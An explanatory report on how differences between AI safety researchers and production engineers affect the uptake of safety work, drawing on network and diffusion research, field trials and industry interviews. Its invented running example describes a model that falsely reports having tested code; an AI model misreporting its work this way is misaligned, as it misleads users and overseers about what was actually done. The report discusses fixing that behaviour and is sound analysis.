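# Heterophily between AI safety researchers and production engineers

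## What is heterophily, and who are the two groups?

Heterophily is the degree to which two people who communicate differ in attributes such as training, beliefs, status or vocabulary. Its opposite, homophily, is the degree to which they are alike, though sociologists also use that word for the tendency of similar people to form ties. Both terms come from research on friendship in the 1940s and 1950s. Scholars who study how new practices spread later borrowed them, because the person promoting a practice usually differs from the people who would have to adopt it. A similar situation arises at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, where some staff look for ways to make models behave safely and others train the models and release them to customers.

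In an invented example, a safety researcher notices that her company's model sometimes says it tested a piece of code when it ran no test. She writes 20,000 example conversations with accurate reports and proposes adding them to the next round of training. In her own trial, they cut false reports by half. The engineer responsible for that round asks how the new data affects latency, which is the time a user waits for a reply, and the model's scores in coding and mathematics. She has measured neither, and the meeting ends without a decision. His questions are sensible because examples with long explanations can teach a model to give longer replies, which are slower and more expensive because it produces text piece by piece. Training on new data can also damage skills that nobody meant to change.

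### Where the terms come from

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton first used the word homophily in print in a 1954 essay on friendship. They defined it as a tendency for friendships to form between people who are alike "in some designated respect" (quoted in *Homophily*, Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019). Heterophily was the same tendency between people who differ in such a respect. Two neighbours can match in income but disagree about politics, so a pair is heterophilous on a particular attribute, and calling them "different" means little without naming it.

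The evidence came from two American housing projects, one with about 700 white families in New Jersey and one with about 800 Black and white families in Pittsburgh. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) went back to the study's archive and described its method in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks*. Interviewers spoke to one member of almost every household and asked them to name their three closest friends. They also asked whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether the two groups got along in this one. Lazarsfeld and Merton labelled residents "liberal" if they answered yes to both questions and "illiberal" if they answered no to both. "Ambivalent" residents opposed mixed housing but said the two groups got along.

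Liberals made up 34 per cent of the white residents in the Pittsburgh housing project, but 45 per cent of their friendships were with other liberals, according to Kurgan and colleagues. Illiberals made up 21 per cent, and 24 per cent of their friendships were with other illiberals, a difference that Lazarsfeld and Merton did not consider statistically significant. Lazarsfeld and Merton left out the Black residents, who were about half the project. About 88 per cent of those residents were liberal, and too few of the others had friends in the project to allow a comparison. The finding that friends share values therefore rests on opinions about one subject, one round of interviews and about half the residents of one project.

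Albrecht and colleagues point to a footnote in which Lazarsfeld and Merton call homophily and heterophily descriptive concepts, not interpretative ones. In an unpublished 1949 manuscript, Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda went further and called homophily "not a fixed tendency" but the result of social and cultural forces. If safety researchers at a company mostly talk to other safety researchers, the term "homophily" describes that pattern without explaining it. The cause could be a seating plan as easily as a shared outlook.

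Several communication researchers took up the terms in the 1960s. In a 1970 article, Everett Rogers and his student Dilip Bhowmik applied them to any two people who interact, friends or not, and treated likeness as a matter of degree. Lazarsfeld and Merton had used an either/or distinction, but Bhowmik (1972), in *Differences in Heterophily and Communication Integration Between Modern and Traditional Indian Villages*, put homophily and heterophily at the two ends of one scale. He measured heterophily as the absolute difference between two people on a chosen variable. For example, if a farmer with two years of schooling consults a farmer with eight, their heterophily score for schooling is six.

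He applied the measure to 680 farmers in eight Indian villages, comparing pairs of friends with pairs in which one farmer went to the other for information or advice. The advice pairs differed more on certain attributes. Friends tended to differ little in status, while advice pairs tended to differ more in what he called change contact, which, as the name suggests, concerns dealings with the agencies that promote new methods. The result is modest, since the data supported only two of his six hypotheses, but it suggests that people can want likeness in a friend and a specific kind of difference in an adviser. If so, a researcher and an engineer could value each other's advice without wanting to be friends.

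### Status, values and who is available

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of several decades of network research, keeps Lazarsfeld and Merton's distinction between two kinds of likeness. Status homophily is likeness in social position, including age, sex, race, education and occupation. Value homophily is likeness in values, attitudes and beliefs. An engineer and a safety researcher who took the same doctorate in the same department are alike in educational status, but they may differ in values if they disagree about how likely a future model is to escape human control. Their common background can hide this disagreement. The review reports that people tend to assume their friends think as they do, because friends often don't discuss the points on which they disagree.

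McPherson and colleagues also separate the likeness that follows from who is available from any likeness beyond that. They call the first baseline homophily and the second inbreeding homophily. A small calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose a company has 100 technical staff, of whom 10 are safety researchers and 90 are production engineers, and suppose everyone picks contacts at random. For a member of a group of size *n* in a staff of size *N*, the expected share of contacts from the same group is

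(*n* − 1) / (*N* − 1).

If 10 safety researchers and 90 engineers formed contacts at random, about 9 per cent (9/99) of a safety researcher's contacts would, on average, be other safety researchers. About 90 per cent (89/99) of an engineer's contacts would be other engineers, even if engineers had no preference for each other. If a survey found that half of safety researchers' contacts were in their own group, the excess over 9 per cent would be inbreeding homophily.

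Inbreeding, as McPherson and colleagues use the term, covers more than personal preference, despite its name. It also includes the effects of smaller structures, such as clubs and committees, and of other attributes that happen to go together with the one under study. In the invented company, the excess might come entirely from the ten safety researchers forming one team and sitting in one room. A manager could change that in an afternoon, but a real aversion to the other group would take longer to change.

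The studies in the review show that employees are especially likely to have ties to others in the same job, and that formal position influences whom people ask for advice. One of those studies, by Judith Blau, is closer to AI companies than most because it dealt with high-energy physicists, a small and highly trained group. Even among them, contacts followed specialty, research accomplishments and whether a person mainly taught or did research. The review predates today's AI laboratories, so it gives a reason to expect similar patterns there but doesn't measure how strong they are.

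This kind of sorting has remedies, at least in some settings. In a study of job searches that McPherson and colleagues cite, women got less support from male contacts than from female ones, but the gap disappeared when the woman and her contact belonged to the same voluntary organisation.

### How new practices spread

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) defines diffusion as the process by which members of a social system communicate a new idea to one another through certain channels over time. Three roles recur in this field. A change agent tries to influence whether people adopt a practice, on behalf of an organisation that promotes it. An opinion leader informally influences other members of their own group through example and advice. A boundary spanner has working ties to two groups and carries information between them.

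Rogers opens his book with a change agent who failed. The Peruvian public health service wanted the people of Los Molinas, a village of 200 families, to boil their drinking water. A health worker named Nelida campaigned there for two years, visited every home several times, and persuaded eleven families. She explained germs to people who believed that boiled water was proper only for the sick. One of the women who boiled her water was already known as sickly, and another was an outsider from the highlands, so neither gave the neighbours an example to follow. Nelida did not approach the village's opinion leaders. She had more success with housewives whose class and background were closer to her own.

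Rogers mostly blames the clash with local belief, but he also blames the social distance between Nelida and the poorer families. We can't tell from a single village how much each contributed. He argues more generally that people exchange ideas most often and most effectively with others like themselves, but that a change agent nearly always knows more about the innovation than the client does. Differences in education and status tend to accompany this difference in knowledge. Rogers still thinks diffusion needs some heterophily, because two people who understand an innovation identically have nothing new to tell each other about it. Later writers call a workable amount of difference "optimal heterophily."

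A housewife in the village of Los Molinas could decide for herself whether to boil water. Rogers calls this an optional decision, and the classic diffusion studies of farmers and doctors were about such decisions. He notes that in organisations, such as companies, collective decisions and decisions by people in authority are more common. Authority decisions generally produce the fastest adoption, although staff may work around them afterwards. The engineer in the invented meeting may like the dataset but lack the power to accept it. In that case, the distance between the safety researcher and whoever has that power is what matters.

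### How a company makes a model, and where each group works

Work on a large AI model usually starts with pre-training. The company feeds a neural network a very large collection of text and code, and often images. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. A large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Production engineers prepare the data, keep the machines working and restart the run when something breaks. Safety researchers tend to have less to do at this point, though some propose removing dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, from the data.

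The resulting model can continue a text convincingly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into something a customer can use. Engineers train it on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Several teams supply examples and scoring methods for their own purposes, all for the same model. The 20,000 conversations in the invented example would compete with coding and mathematics data for a share of this training mix, which is why the engineer asked about scores that the safety researcher had no interest in changing.

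The company evaluates successive versions of the model during post-training, and a poor result leads to more post-training. Safety researchers write tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour and try to provoke it. Production engineers look for regressions, meaning scores that have dropped since the previous version, and compare the candidates for release.

In the last stage, serving, the company runs the finished model on its servers and customers send it requests. Production engineers are responsible for speed, cost and reliability. Safety researchers may contribute classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and replies for dangerous content. Each check uses computing power and can make customers wait longer, so the question about latency comes up again here, more directly.

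In this report, a safety researcher is someone whose main work is finding or testing ways to make AI models behave safely, inside or outside a company. A production engineer is someone responsible for training, serving or shipping the models a company releases, whatever their job title. To land a change is to get it accepted into the model or system the company ships. Some safety researchers work far from production, for example on the internal workings of models already on sale, and have no changes to land.

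The two groups overlap. A person who designs a scoring method for honest answers may also start the training run that uses it, and she belongs to both groups. Job titles do not reliably distinguish the groups, because a company can give all its technical staff the same one. Team names do not either, because an "alignment" team may own part of post-training at one company and mainly publish papers at another. Any comparison of the two groups is therefore a comparison of kinds of work, and the number of people in each group depends on how the groups are defined.

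The practical question is whether the difference between these groups keeps useful safety work out of shipped models and, if so, what would reduce that effect. A rejected proposal alone doesn't show that it does. If the 20,000 conversations do ruin the model's coding scores, the engineer was right to hold them back, and he would have refused a researcher with his exact background too. Heterophily is the cause only when the work was good enough to use and a pair with more in common would have got it into the model, for instance because the researcher would have known to measure latency and coding scores before the meeting.

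## When does difference block communication, and when does it help?

The main claim about likeness in Rogers and Bhowmik's 1970 article is that communication is more effective when the two people are alike. "Effective" means that the listener understands the message, or changes their behaviour, roughly as the speaker intended. An engineer who hears another engineer say "regression" takes it to mean a score that has dropped. A safety researcher with a background in statistics might think of fitting a line to data, and the researcher and the engineer could talk for several minutes before noticing the misunderstanding.

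They also claim that effective communication makes people more alike in what they know, believe and do. Chou (1966), in *Homophily in Interaction Patterns in the Diffusion of Innovations in Colombian Villages*, a thesis that Rogers supervised, had already described likeness and interaction as a loop. A little likeness leads to more conversation, which produces more likeness, until neither can grow any further. The loop can change knowledge and habits, but not age. It also makes surveys hard to interpret, because when people who often talk to each other hold similar views, either the similarity or the talking may have come first.

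Rogers and Bhowmik allowed that a speaker who is very unlike the listener can still get through with enough empathy, by which they meant the ability to imagine oneself in another person's role. The safety researcher in the invented meeting didn't need an engineer's training to think of measuring latency, but she did need to picture what the engineer would have to answer for if the next model were slower. Such empathy presumably takes some knowledge of the other person's work, so it may be a way to gain some of the missing similarity rather than a complete substitute for it.

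### Early evidence from villages

Rogers's students at Michigan State University studied these ideas among farmers in the 1960s and early 1970s. Chou used interviews from three Colombian villages, 160 in 1963 and 136 in 1965, to compare people with their friends and with those they asked for information. Friends tended to be alike on her measures, which included literacy, use of mass media and social status. Pairs who exchanged information also tended to be alike, but not clearly enough to confirm the hypothesis. This fits Bhowmik's later finding about friends and advisers in India.

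*Homophily in the Diffusion of Innovations in Brazilian Communities* (Ho, 1969) cites an earlier Colombian study by Rogers and van Es, which sorted farmers into categories by how early they took up new methods. In 117 of 177 pairs (66 per cent), the farmer who gave advice belonged to the same category as the one who asked, or to a neighbouring one. This may reflect only who was available, rather than a preference for similar people. Rogers's five standard categories contain 2.5, 13.5, 34, 34 and 16 per cent of a population. If the villages had those proportions, farmers who picked advisers at random would have chosen someone in the same or a neighbouring category about 71 per cent of the time.

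Ho's own study covered 1,307 people in 20 Brazilian communities. He expected less homophily in communities with more literacy, more mass media and more contact with change agents, because he thought people in more modern communities would consult specialists instead of neighbours like themselves. He tested 28 such hypotheses and confirmed none. Two relationships were statistically significant in the direction opposite to his prediction, which is about what chance would produce in that many tests.

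These theses are not independent checks on each other, because they came from one department under one supervisor, and Ho and Bhowmik drew on the same research project. They recorded who talked to whom, but not whether listeners understood or believed what they heard. The village studies therefore give fair support to the claim that friends are alike, but little support to the claim that likeness makes advice work better.

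### When everyone knows the same things

Rogers himself, writing with Lynne Svenning in 1969, called homophily "an invisible barrier" to new practices, in a passage that Ho quotes. New ideas usually reached a village through its higher-status farmers, who had more contact with cities and mass media. Those farmers mostly talked to one another, so the ideas were slow to reach poorer villagers. Ho adds the case of a Lebanese villager who told an interviewer that rich people had radios but nobody around him did.

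In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), Mark Granovetter argued that news from other circles reaches people mainly through acquaintances. He rated a tie's strength by the time two people spend together, their emotional closeness and the favours they exchange. If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably meet, and the three will soon share most of their news. Strong ties tend to create further links around them, so the only link between two circles is unlikely to be a strong tie.

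Granovetter's evidence came from professional, technical and managerial workers near Boston who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found the new job through a contact, about 17 per cent saw that contact often, 56 per cent occasionally and 28 per cent rarely. Most people have many more acquaintances than close friends, so these figures do not show that any single acquaintance is more useful than a friend. Granovetter expected weak ties to be heterophilous more often than strong ties, which usually connect similar people. But a weak tie can also connect similar people. Two safety researchers who meet only once a year at a conference have a weak tie and may agree about everything.

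Rogers and Bhowmik tried to reconcile the drawbacks of likeness with its benefits. In their view, two people communicate best when they differ in knowledge of the subject but are alike in most other relevant respects, such as education and status, a condition known as optimal heterophily. Mark Alpert and Thomas Anderson published an early test of the idea in 1973, but it is hard to test well. Any two people are alike in some attributes and different in others, so a researcher who chooses the attributes after seeing the results can nearly always find a mixture that looks optimal. In a stricter test, researchers would specify in advance which attributes should match and which should differ.

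*Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026) uses an economic model to describe more specifically when difference is useful. People in the model choose between a safe option and a risky one whose benefit is unknown. Each person sees which of her friends in the previous generation took the risk, what it cost them and whether they came out ahead. A friend's success is informative only if the risky option had a real cost for that friend, because someone who could choose it for free would have come out ahead even if it had no benefit.

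People therefore learn most from friends with costs like their own, provided that some of those friends have tried the option. If everyone in a group plays safe, its members never see a result and may keep playing safe even though the risky option would be better for them. Aybas and Jackson call this sample herding. People with more friends are more likely to know someone outside their group. Suppose that each friend has a 90 per cent chance of coming from a person's own group. Someone with three friends then has a 73 per cent chance of having none in the other group, but with 20 friends the chance is only 12 per cent. So homophily hampers learning in sparse networks and improves it in sufficiently dense ones.

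Contacts in another group help most at the start, when no one in one's own group has tried the option. Once some members have tried it, people learn more from them. The model suggests that engineers at the invented company would first hear about a new kind of safety data from the researchers who made it. After one training team had used the data, other engineers would learn more from that team's experience than from anything the researchers could add.

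Aybas and Jackson note that an earlier model by Lobel and Sadler (2016) gave the opposite result, with homophily more useful in sparse networks. Lobel and Sadler assume that the information already exists and people only pass it along, whereas Aybas and Jackson assume that someone has to try an option before anyone can learn about it. The second assumption seems closer to the case of a proposed training change, since the change's effect on a large model is uncertain until someone runs it.

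### How long two groups take to agree

Some disagreements persist even when both sides have access to the same facts. In an American poll in October 2004, 47 per cent of Republicans believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion, compared with 9 per cent of Democrats. By March 2006 the figures were 41 and 7 per cent. In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, Golub and Jackson (2011; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2012) start from these polls and ask how far the pattern of contacts between people could, on its own, explain such slow change.

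In their model, each person's opinion is a number. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with the average of their contacts' opinions from the round before. The simplest case has two large groups of equal size. Two members of the same group are in contact with probability *p*, and two people in different groups with probability *q*. On average, a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) of a person's contacts is in their own group and *q*/(*p* + *q*) is in the other.

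Suppose safety researchers put the chance that the 20,000 conversations will damage the model's coding scores at 20 per cent, while engineers put it at 60 per cent. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, nine tenths of a researcher's contacts say 20 and one tenth say 60, so she moves to 24. By the same calculation an engineer moves to 56, and the gap falls from 40 points to 32. In general,

new gap = *h* × old gap, where *h* = (*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q*).

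In this case, Golub and Jackson measure homophily with *h*, which is 0 when people ignore group membership in choosing contacts and 1 when the groups have no contact. After *t* rounds, the gap is *h* to the power *t* times its original size. The table applies this formula to four cases, each starting from a gap of 40 points.

| *p* and *q* | Contacts outside the group | *h* | Gap after one round | Rounds until about 1% of the gap remains |
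|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 5% | 0.9 | 36 points | 44 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 10% | 0.8 | 32 points | 21 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 30% | 0.4 | 16 points | 5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 points | 1 |

The first few outside contacts make the most difference. Raising their share from 5 to 10 per cent saves 23 rounds, while raising it from 10 to 30 per cent saves 16.

Adding contacts without changing the proportion from each group does not speed up agreement, as long as the network is not very sparse. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) gives the example of a person with nine friends in her own group and one outside it. If she doubles her friends to eighteen and two, outsiders still supply a tenth of the influence on her. But when people pass news on to everyone they know, extra contacts make it spread faster, and homophily has no effect on the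 average time it takes. A warning that a dataset contains a bug might therefore cross a company in a day, while a disagreement about whether the dataset is worth using lasts for months.

It is less certain how well the model describes real opinions. In *Does Homophily Predict Consensus Times?* (2012), Golub and Jackson tested their predictions on records of real high-school friendships, but they simulated the averaging on a computer. They also cite an experiment by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2010) that supports the model's rule for updating opinions, at least in a laboratory. In that experiment, repeated averaging described people's behaviour better than more sophisticated rules did.

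The basic model leaves out distrust, since people give equal weight to contacts in either group. If members of both groups gave outsiders' views half the weight of insiders' views, *h* would rise from 0.8 to about 0.89 and the number of rounds would roughly double. In the basic model, people also don't hold on to their original opinions. Golub and Jackson consider a variant in which everyone does so to some extent, and the groups never fully agree. If people give their original opinion 10 per cent of the weight in every round, the 40-point gap settles at about 14 points when *h* is 0.8 and about 6 when it is 0.4.

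People can also agree on a wrong answer, because a person's influence on the final opinion depends on how many contacts she has, not on how much she knows. In a company with 10 safety researchers and 90 engineers, all with the same number of contacts, everyone would end up at 56 per cent even if the researchers had run the experiment and the engineers were guessing. Golub and Jackson examine a related case, in which a minority holds most of the evidence for the better policy. After talking among themselves, the majority votes for the worse policy, and the more homophilous the society is, the longer it takes to change course.

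The model's most serious omission is conflict of interest. Golub and Jackson set aside differences in what people want and any reason they might have to distort information. A researcher and an engineer could agree there is a 40 per cent chance that the new data will lower the coding scores and still disagree about whether more honest reports are worth that risk. In this model, more contact would not resolve that disagreement.

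### Whose advice do farmers follow?

A field trial can test whether people are more easily persuaded by others like them to adopt a real practice that takes work. *Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014) reports a trial that promoted two farming methods in Malawi. These were pit planting (sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture) in dry districts and a type of composting in wetter ones. The trial covered 168 villages, of which 48, chosen at random, received no campaign.

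Each of the other 120 villages was randomly assigned a government extension worker (the usual change agent in farming), one "lead farmer" or five "peer farmers" to promote the method. Lead farmers were better educated and had more land than their neighbours. Peer farmers were meant to be average but were slightly better off. Half of the communicators in each group could earn a reward, such as a bag of fertiliser or a package of seeds, if knowledge of the method in their village rose by 20 percentage points in the first year and use of it rose by 20 points in the second. The maximum reward was worth about 80 dollars per village in all three groups.

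The trial compared a well-connected and respected lead farmer with peer farmers whose farms were easier for villagers to compare with their own. Villagers were more often related to the lead farmer than to a peer farmer, talked to him more regularly, and rated him more trustworthy and skilled. But 43 per cent of them considered the average peer farmer's land similar in size to their own, while 34 per cent said the same of the lead farmer's.

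The table gives BenYishay and Mobarak's estimates of the effect on ordinary villagers, as percentage points above the villages without a campaign.

| Outcome | Extension worker | Lead farmer | Peer farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge after one year, no reward | 18 to 20 | 7 to 9 | 3, not significant |
| Knowledge after one year, with reward | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Use of pit planting after two years, with reward | 5.5 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
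| Use of composting after two years, with reward | 19.0 | 14.4 | 26.1 |

Peer farmers who were not offered a reward achieved almost nothing, because they barely learned the methods themselves. Those offered a reward scored about twice as high on tests as similar farmers without the role, and about three quarters of villagers said the peer farmer had held a training session or demonstration. By the second year, use of both methods was highest in the villages with rewarded peer farmers. Only 1 per cent of farmers in the villages without a campaign used pit planting, so an increase of 10 percentage points is large in relative terms, though most farmers still did not adopt it.

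BenYishay and Mobarak conclude that comparable circumstances explain the result. Peer farmers were most persuasive when their land and use of inputs were most like those of the person they advised. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the reward, because the trial randomly assigned rewards and types of communicator but not degrees of similarity. There were also five peer farmers to one lead farmer. When BenYishay and Mobarak adjusted for the number of communicators per head, villages with rewarded peer farmers still had adoption rates about 18 points higher than those with rewarded lead farmers. But the adjustment relies on differences in village size, and it can't fully separate the effect of having five communicators from the effect of their being ordinary farmers rather than prominent ones.

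The unrewarded extension workers were outsiders with different jobs, yet they raised farmers' knowledge more than anyone else in the first year. This surprised BenYishay and Mobarak, and the advantage did not generally carry over into use of the methods. It may be that an outsider can teach the facts of a technique, but farmers look to someone with a similar plot before deciding whether it will pay. These results come from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. A later version, *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2019), appeared in a journal.

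### An experiment that assigned similar contacts

An online experiment by Centola (2011), *An experimental study of homophily in the adoption of health behavior*, came closer to isolating the effect of similarity. Centola pointed out that similar people may influence each other more, but that unhealthy people who mostly know other unhealthy people may never meet the healthier people who tend to take up new habits first. Surveys can't easily separate these effects because people choose their own friends.

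Centola built a fitness website and assigned each participant six "health buddies", according to *Experimenting with Buddies* (van der Leij, 2011), a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as his study. Participants could see their buddies' profiles and activities. Centola matched buddies by age, gender and body mass index in some communities but not in others. The pattern of links was the same in both, so the communities differed only in how similar the linked people were. He then had a dummy participant start using an online diet diary, which others could learn about only through a buddy who had signed up.

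According to *Diffusing Health Innovations*, a summary from Centola's research group, the experiment used ten communities. The diary spread much further in communities with matched buddies. The first user, a dummy participant, was not obese, yet obese participants gained the most from matching, so the diary did not spread only among people like the first user. Ten is a small sample when whole communities are being compared, but random assignment makes the result more convincing than a survey of existing friends would be.

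Van der Leij explains why Centola's result is compatible with Golub and Jackson's model, in which homophily slows agreement. In most models, more homophily means fewer links between groups, and every link carries equal weight. Centola kept the pattern of links fixed and found that links between similar people carried more influence. A company that seats all its safety researchers together changes the pattern of links, which would slow agreement in Golub and Jackson's model. If it instead pairs each engineer with a researcher who used to do the same job, it makes the linked people more alike without changing the pattern. Centola's result suggests that this would make each contact more persuasive.

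Signing up for a diary is a yes-or-no act, and Van der Leij notes that the result may not hold for behaviour that varies by degree, such as the time a person invests in an activity. Each participant could also choose whether to sign up, whereas an engineer who wants to accept new training data may need several colleagues to agree.

Van der Leij also describes an earlier experiment, from 2010, in which Centola compared tightly clustered networks, where people's contacts tend to know each other, with random ones, where long-distance links are common. Registration for a health forum reached more people in the clustered networks. If one invitation had been enough, the random networks should have done better. Van der Leij's explanation is that people often need to see two or more friends adopt something before they follow. A single weak tie, such as an acquaintance in another team, may therefore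 be enough to bring an engineer news of a safety technique, but not enough to get him to use it.

### Which kinds of likeness matter

The evidence is strongest for similarity in circumstances. In Malawi it was associated with persuasion even though lead farmers had the advantage in trust and personal connections. Aybas and Jackson's model offers a reason, which is that a result is most informative when it comes from someone with similar costs. For a production engineer, the relevant circumstances probably include model size, computing budget and latency limits. A safety researcher who has tested a method only on a small model is somewhat like a lead farmer with more land than his neighbours. The engineer can't tell from her results whether the method will work for him.

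The case for likeness in personal background is weaker. Friends in the Colombian and Indian villages tended to be alike in status, but that doesn't show that likeness in status made people more likely to adopt an innovation. Centola matched people on age, gender and body mass index together. Body mass index has an obvious connection with dieting, so his experiment can't show whether matching on age and gender alone would have made a difference.

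A difference in knowledge does not have to block communication, since the extension workers in Malawi taught well despite being outsiders. An engineer may have no trouble learning from a researcher with a different education if her evidence comes from a setting like his own.

None of these experiments tested the effect of similar values. The Malawian farmers could expect to grow more maize if they adopted the methods, and people who join a fitness website generally want to get fit. The communicator and the listener wanted broadly the same thing, so the experiments don't show whether being in comparable circumstances would help a safety researcher persuade an engineer who understands the proposal but would rather ship the model sooner.

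## How different are safety researchers and production engineers?

If people are most persuaded by others in circumstances like their own, the important differences are those that lead a safety researcher and a production engineer to judge the same proposal differently. They may have different skills, their employers may reward them for different results, and they may use different words. Surveys give rough figures on skills and vocabulary, but few respondents clearly belong to either group. The evidence on rewards comes mainly from one insider.

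### Training

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people about their knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Of the respondents, 66 per cent were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

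Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning concepts and four safety concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety researchers rated themselves slightly lower than the others on machine learning. The difference was clearest for harder concepts such as Markov random fields, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

This is weak evidence of a gap in training. Nine per cent of 111 is about ten safety researchers, but Field's averages for their beliefs are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example), so apparently only seven of them answered those questions. The industry averages likewise fit a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. The industry category combined engineers with researchers, so it's unclear how many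 of the 14 trained or shipped models.

Field also took the machine-learning concepts from Stanford course material. An engineer can keep a training run going on thousands of chips without knowing what a Markov random field is, and a researcher who does know may never have started a large run. A survey of production skills could therefore find a much larger gap than Field did, or a gap in different areas.

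An insider's account suggests that some of the two groups' work is very similar. Rohin Shah leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as people at most intellectual work.) Rob Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, which published the interview in 2026. Shah described a kind of near-term alignment research in which researchers look at what goes wrong with current models, forecast the problems of the next few models, and fix them with fairly ordinary machine learning. He called this work "very, very, very similar" to capabilities research, which aims to make models better at tasks.

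If Shah is right, the researcher with 20,000 conversations about honest test reports does much the same work as a colleague who prepares coding data. Both collect examples, train a model on them and compare the scores. But Shah was comparing tasks, not people's backgrounds, to explain why AI systems that can speed up capabilities research should also be able to speed up alignment research. He added that the differences between the two kinds of research are particularly large today and will probably shrink. Capabilities research is also only part of what production engineers do, and an engineer who keeps the servers running may have little in common with either kind of researcher.

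Shah said that over the previous year or two, his own team had come to need more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. Its need had shifted towards people who are happy to get a straightforward improvement into the product, and away from those who would rather search for the best possible solution and publish it. The team had plenty of ideas, but putting them into practice without damaging something else was harder. Shah still wanted research judgement and machine-learning skills, because someone has to build a good test of whether the new system works. Google DeepMind's security team was also hiring engineers for AI control, which tries to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its operators.

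New hires of this kind will presumably have more in common with production engineers than their predecessors did. But the change suggests that the team had too few people with those skills, which supports the idea of a gap. Shah gave no numbers, and he was describing one team at one company.

Some people also move between the two kinds of work. Shah's manager, Anca Dragan, started out as head of safety and now co-leads post-training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Her move is one example at a senior level and doesn't show how common such moves are.

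AI tools may narrow the gap further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and reported that they were all becoming more "full-stack", or able to work on more layers of a software system. Its alignment and safety staff, for example, used Claude to visualize their data. But the finding comes from a company that sells the tool, and visualizing data is very different from running a production system. Researchers who can get Claude to write a latency test also still need to know that latency matters.

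### What each group gains from its work

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah contrasted work that earns academic credit with work that a company can use. Academic researchers gain from publishing often and presenting novel methods, so a complicated technique can benefit them more than a simple one. Shah advised researchers who want companies to use their work to choose the simplest method that solves the problem, and to turn to something fancier only if they have tried hard with the obvious approaches and failed.

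Shah's harsher version was that academia rewards poorly tuned baselines. A baseline is an existing or default method that a new one has to beat, and tuning it means adjusting its settings until it performs as well as it can. A researcher may set up the baseline once and then spend months improving her own method, which wins the comparison partly because she worked harder on it. Shah did not accuse researchers of doing this on purpose. Reviewers would object to a poorly tuned baseline, but it is hard to spot in a finished paper.

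Suppose the model in the invented example falsely claims to have tested code in 10 per cent of the relevant conversations, and training on the researcher's 20,000 examples reduces this to 5 per cent. As a baseline, she adds a sentence to the model's standing instructions telling it to report only tests that it ran. She tries one wording, and the rate falls to 8 per cent. She can then write in a paper that her dataset did better than the instruction. That comparison may satisfy a reviewer, but an engineer wants to know whether a simpler fix would be enough. An engineer who spent an afternoon rewording the sentence might also get the rate down to 5 per cent, and the company could use the sentence the same day without retraining the model.

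Production teams face a different pressure because companies try to keep launch schedules short. Shah said that people writing an evaluation that must be finished before a launch have a strong incentive to make it quick to run, although they could probably make a better one with more time. Safety staff at a company may therefore have deadlines much like an engineer's, while university researchers work to conference deadlines.

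Shah addressed his advice about simple methods to people outside the companies. It's less clear how far the contrast applies between two employees of the same company, since a manager there could reward a safety researcher for landed changes, papers or both. His remarks about hiring suggest that the preference for papers also exists inside companies, but they don't show how common it is. Shah also speaks as a potential user of the research. An academic might reply that a complicated method no company can use this year may lead to a better one later, and Shah agreed that research with other aims can be valuable.

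All of this comes from an experienced insider, who gives no figures. Someone could test parts of it by comparing how one company decides promotions for the two groups, or by retuning the baselines in a sample of safety papers and counting how many of the reported improvements remain.

### Vocabulary and beliefs

The table shows how many of Field's respondents had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

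| Concept | Rough meaning | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
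| Machine-learning algorithms | Procedures by which a computer learns from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method for estimating the probability of an outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% |

In Field's results, 21 per cent of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract makes the safety terms seem less familiar than they were, because it gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at all.

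Many respondents also did not know the harder machine-learning concepts well. About two fifths of these machine-learning experts barely knew empirical risk minimisation, which makes it less surprising that three fifths barely knew scalable oversight. Specialists in any large field are unfamiliar with much of each other's terminology.

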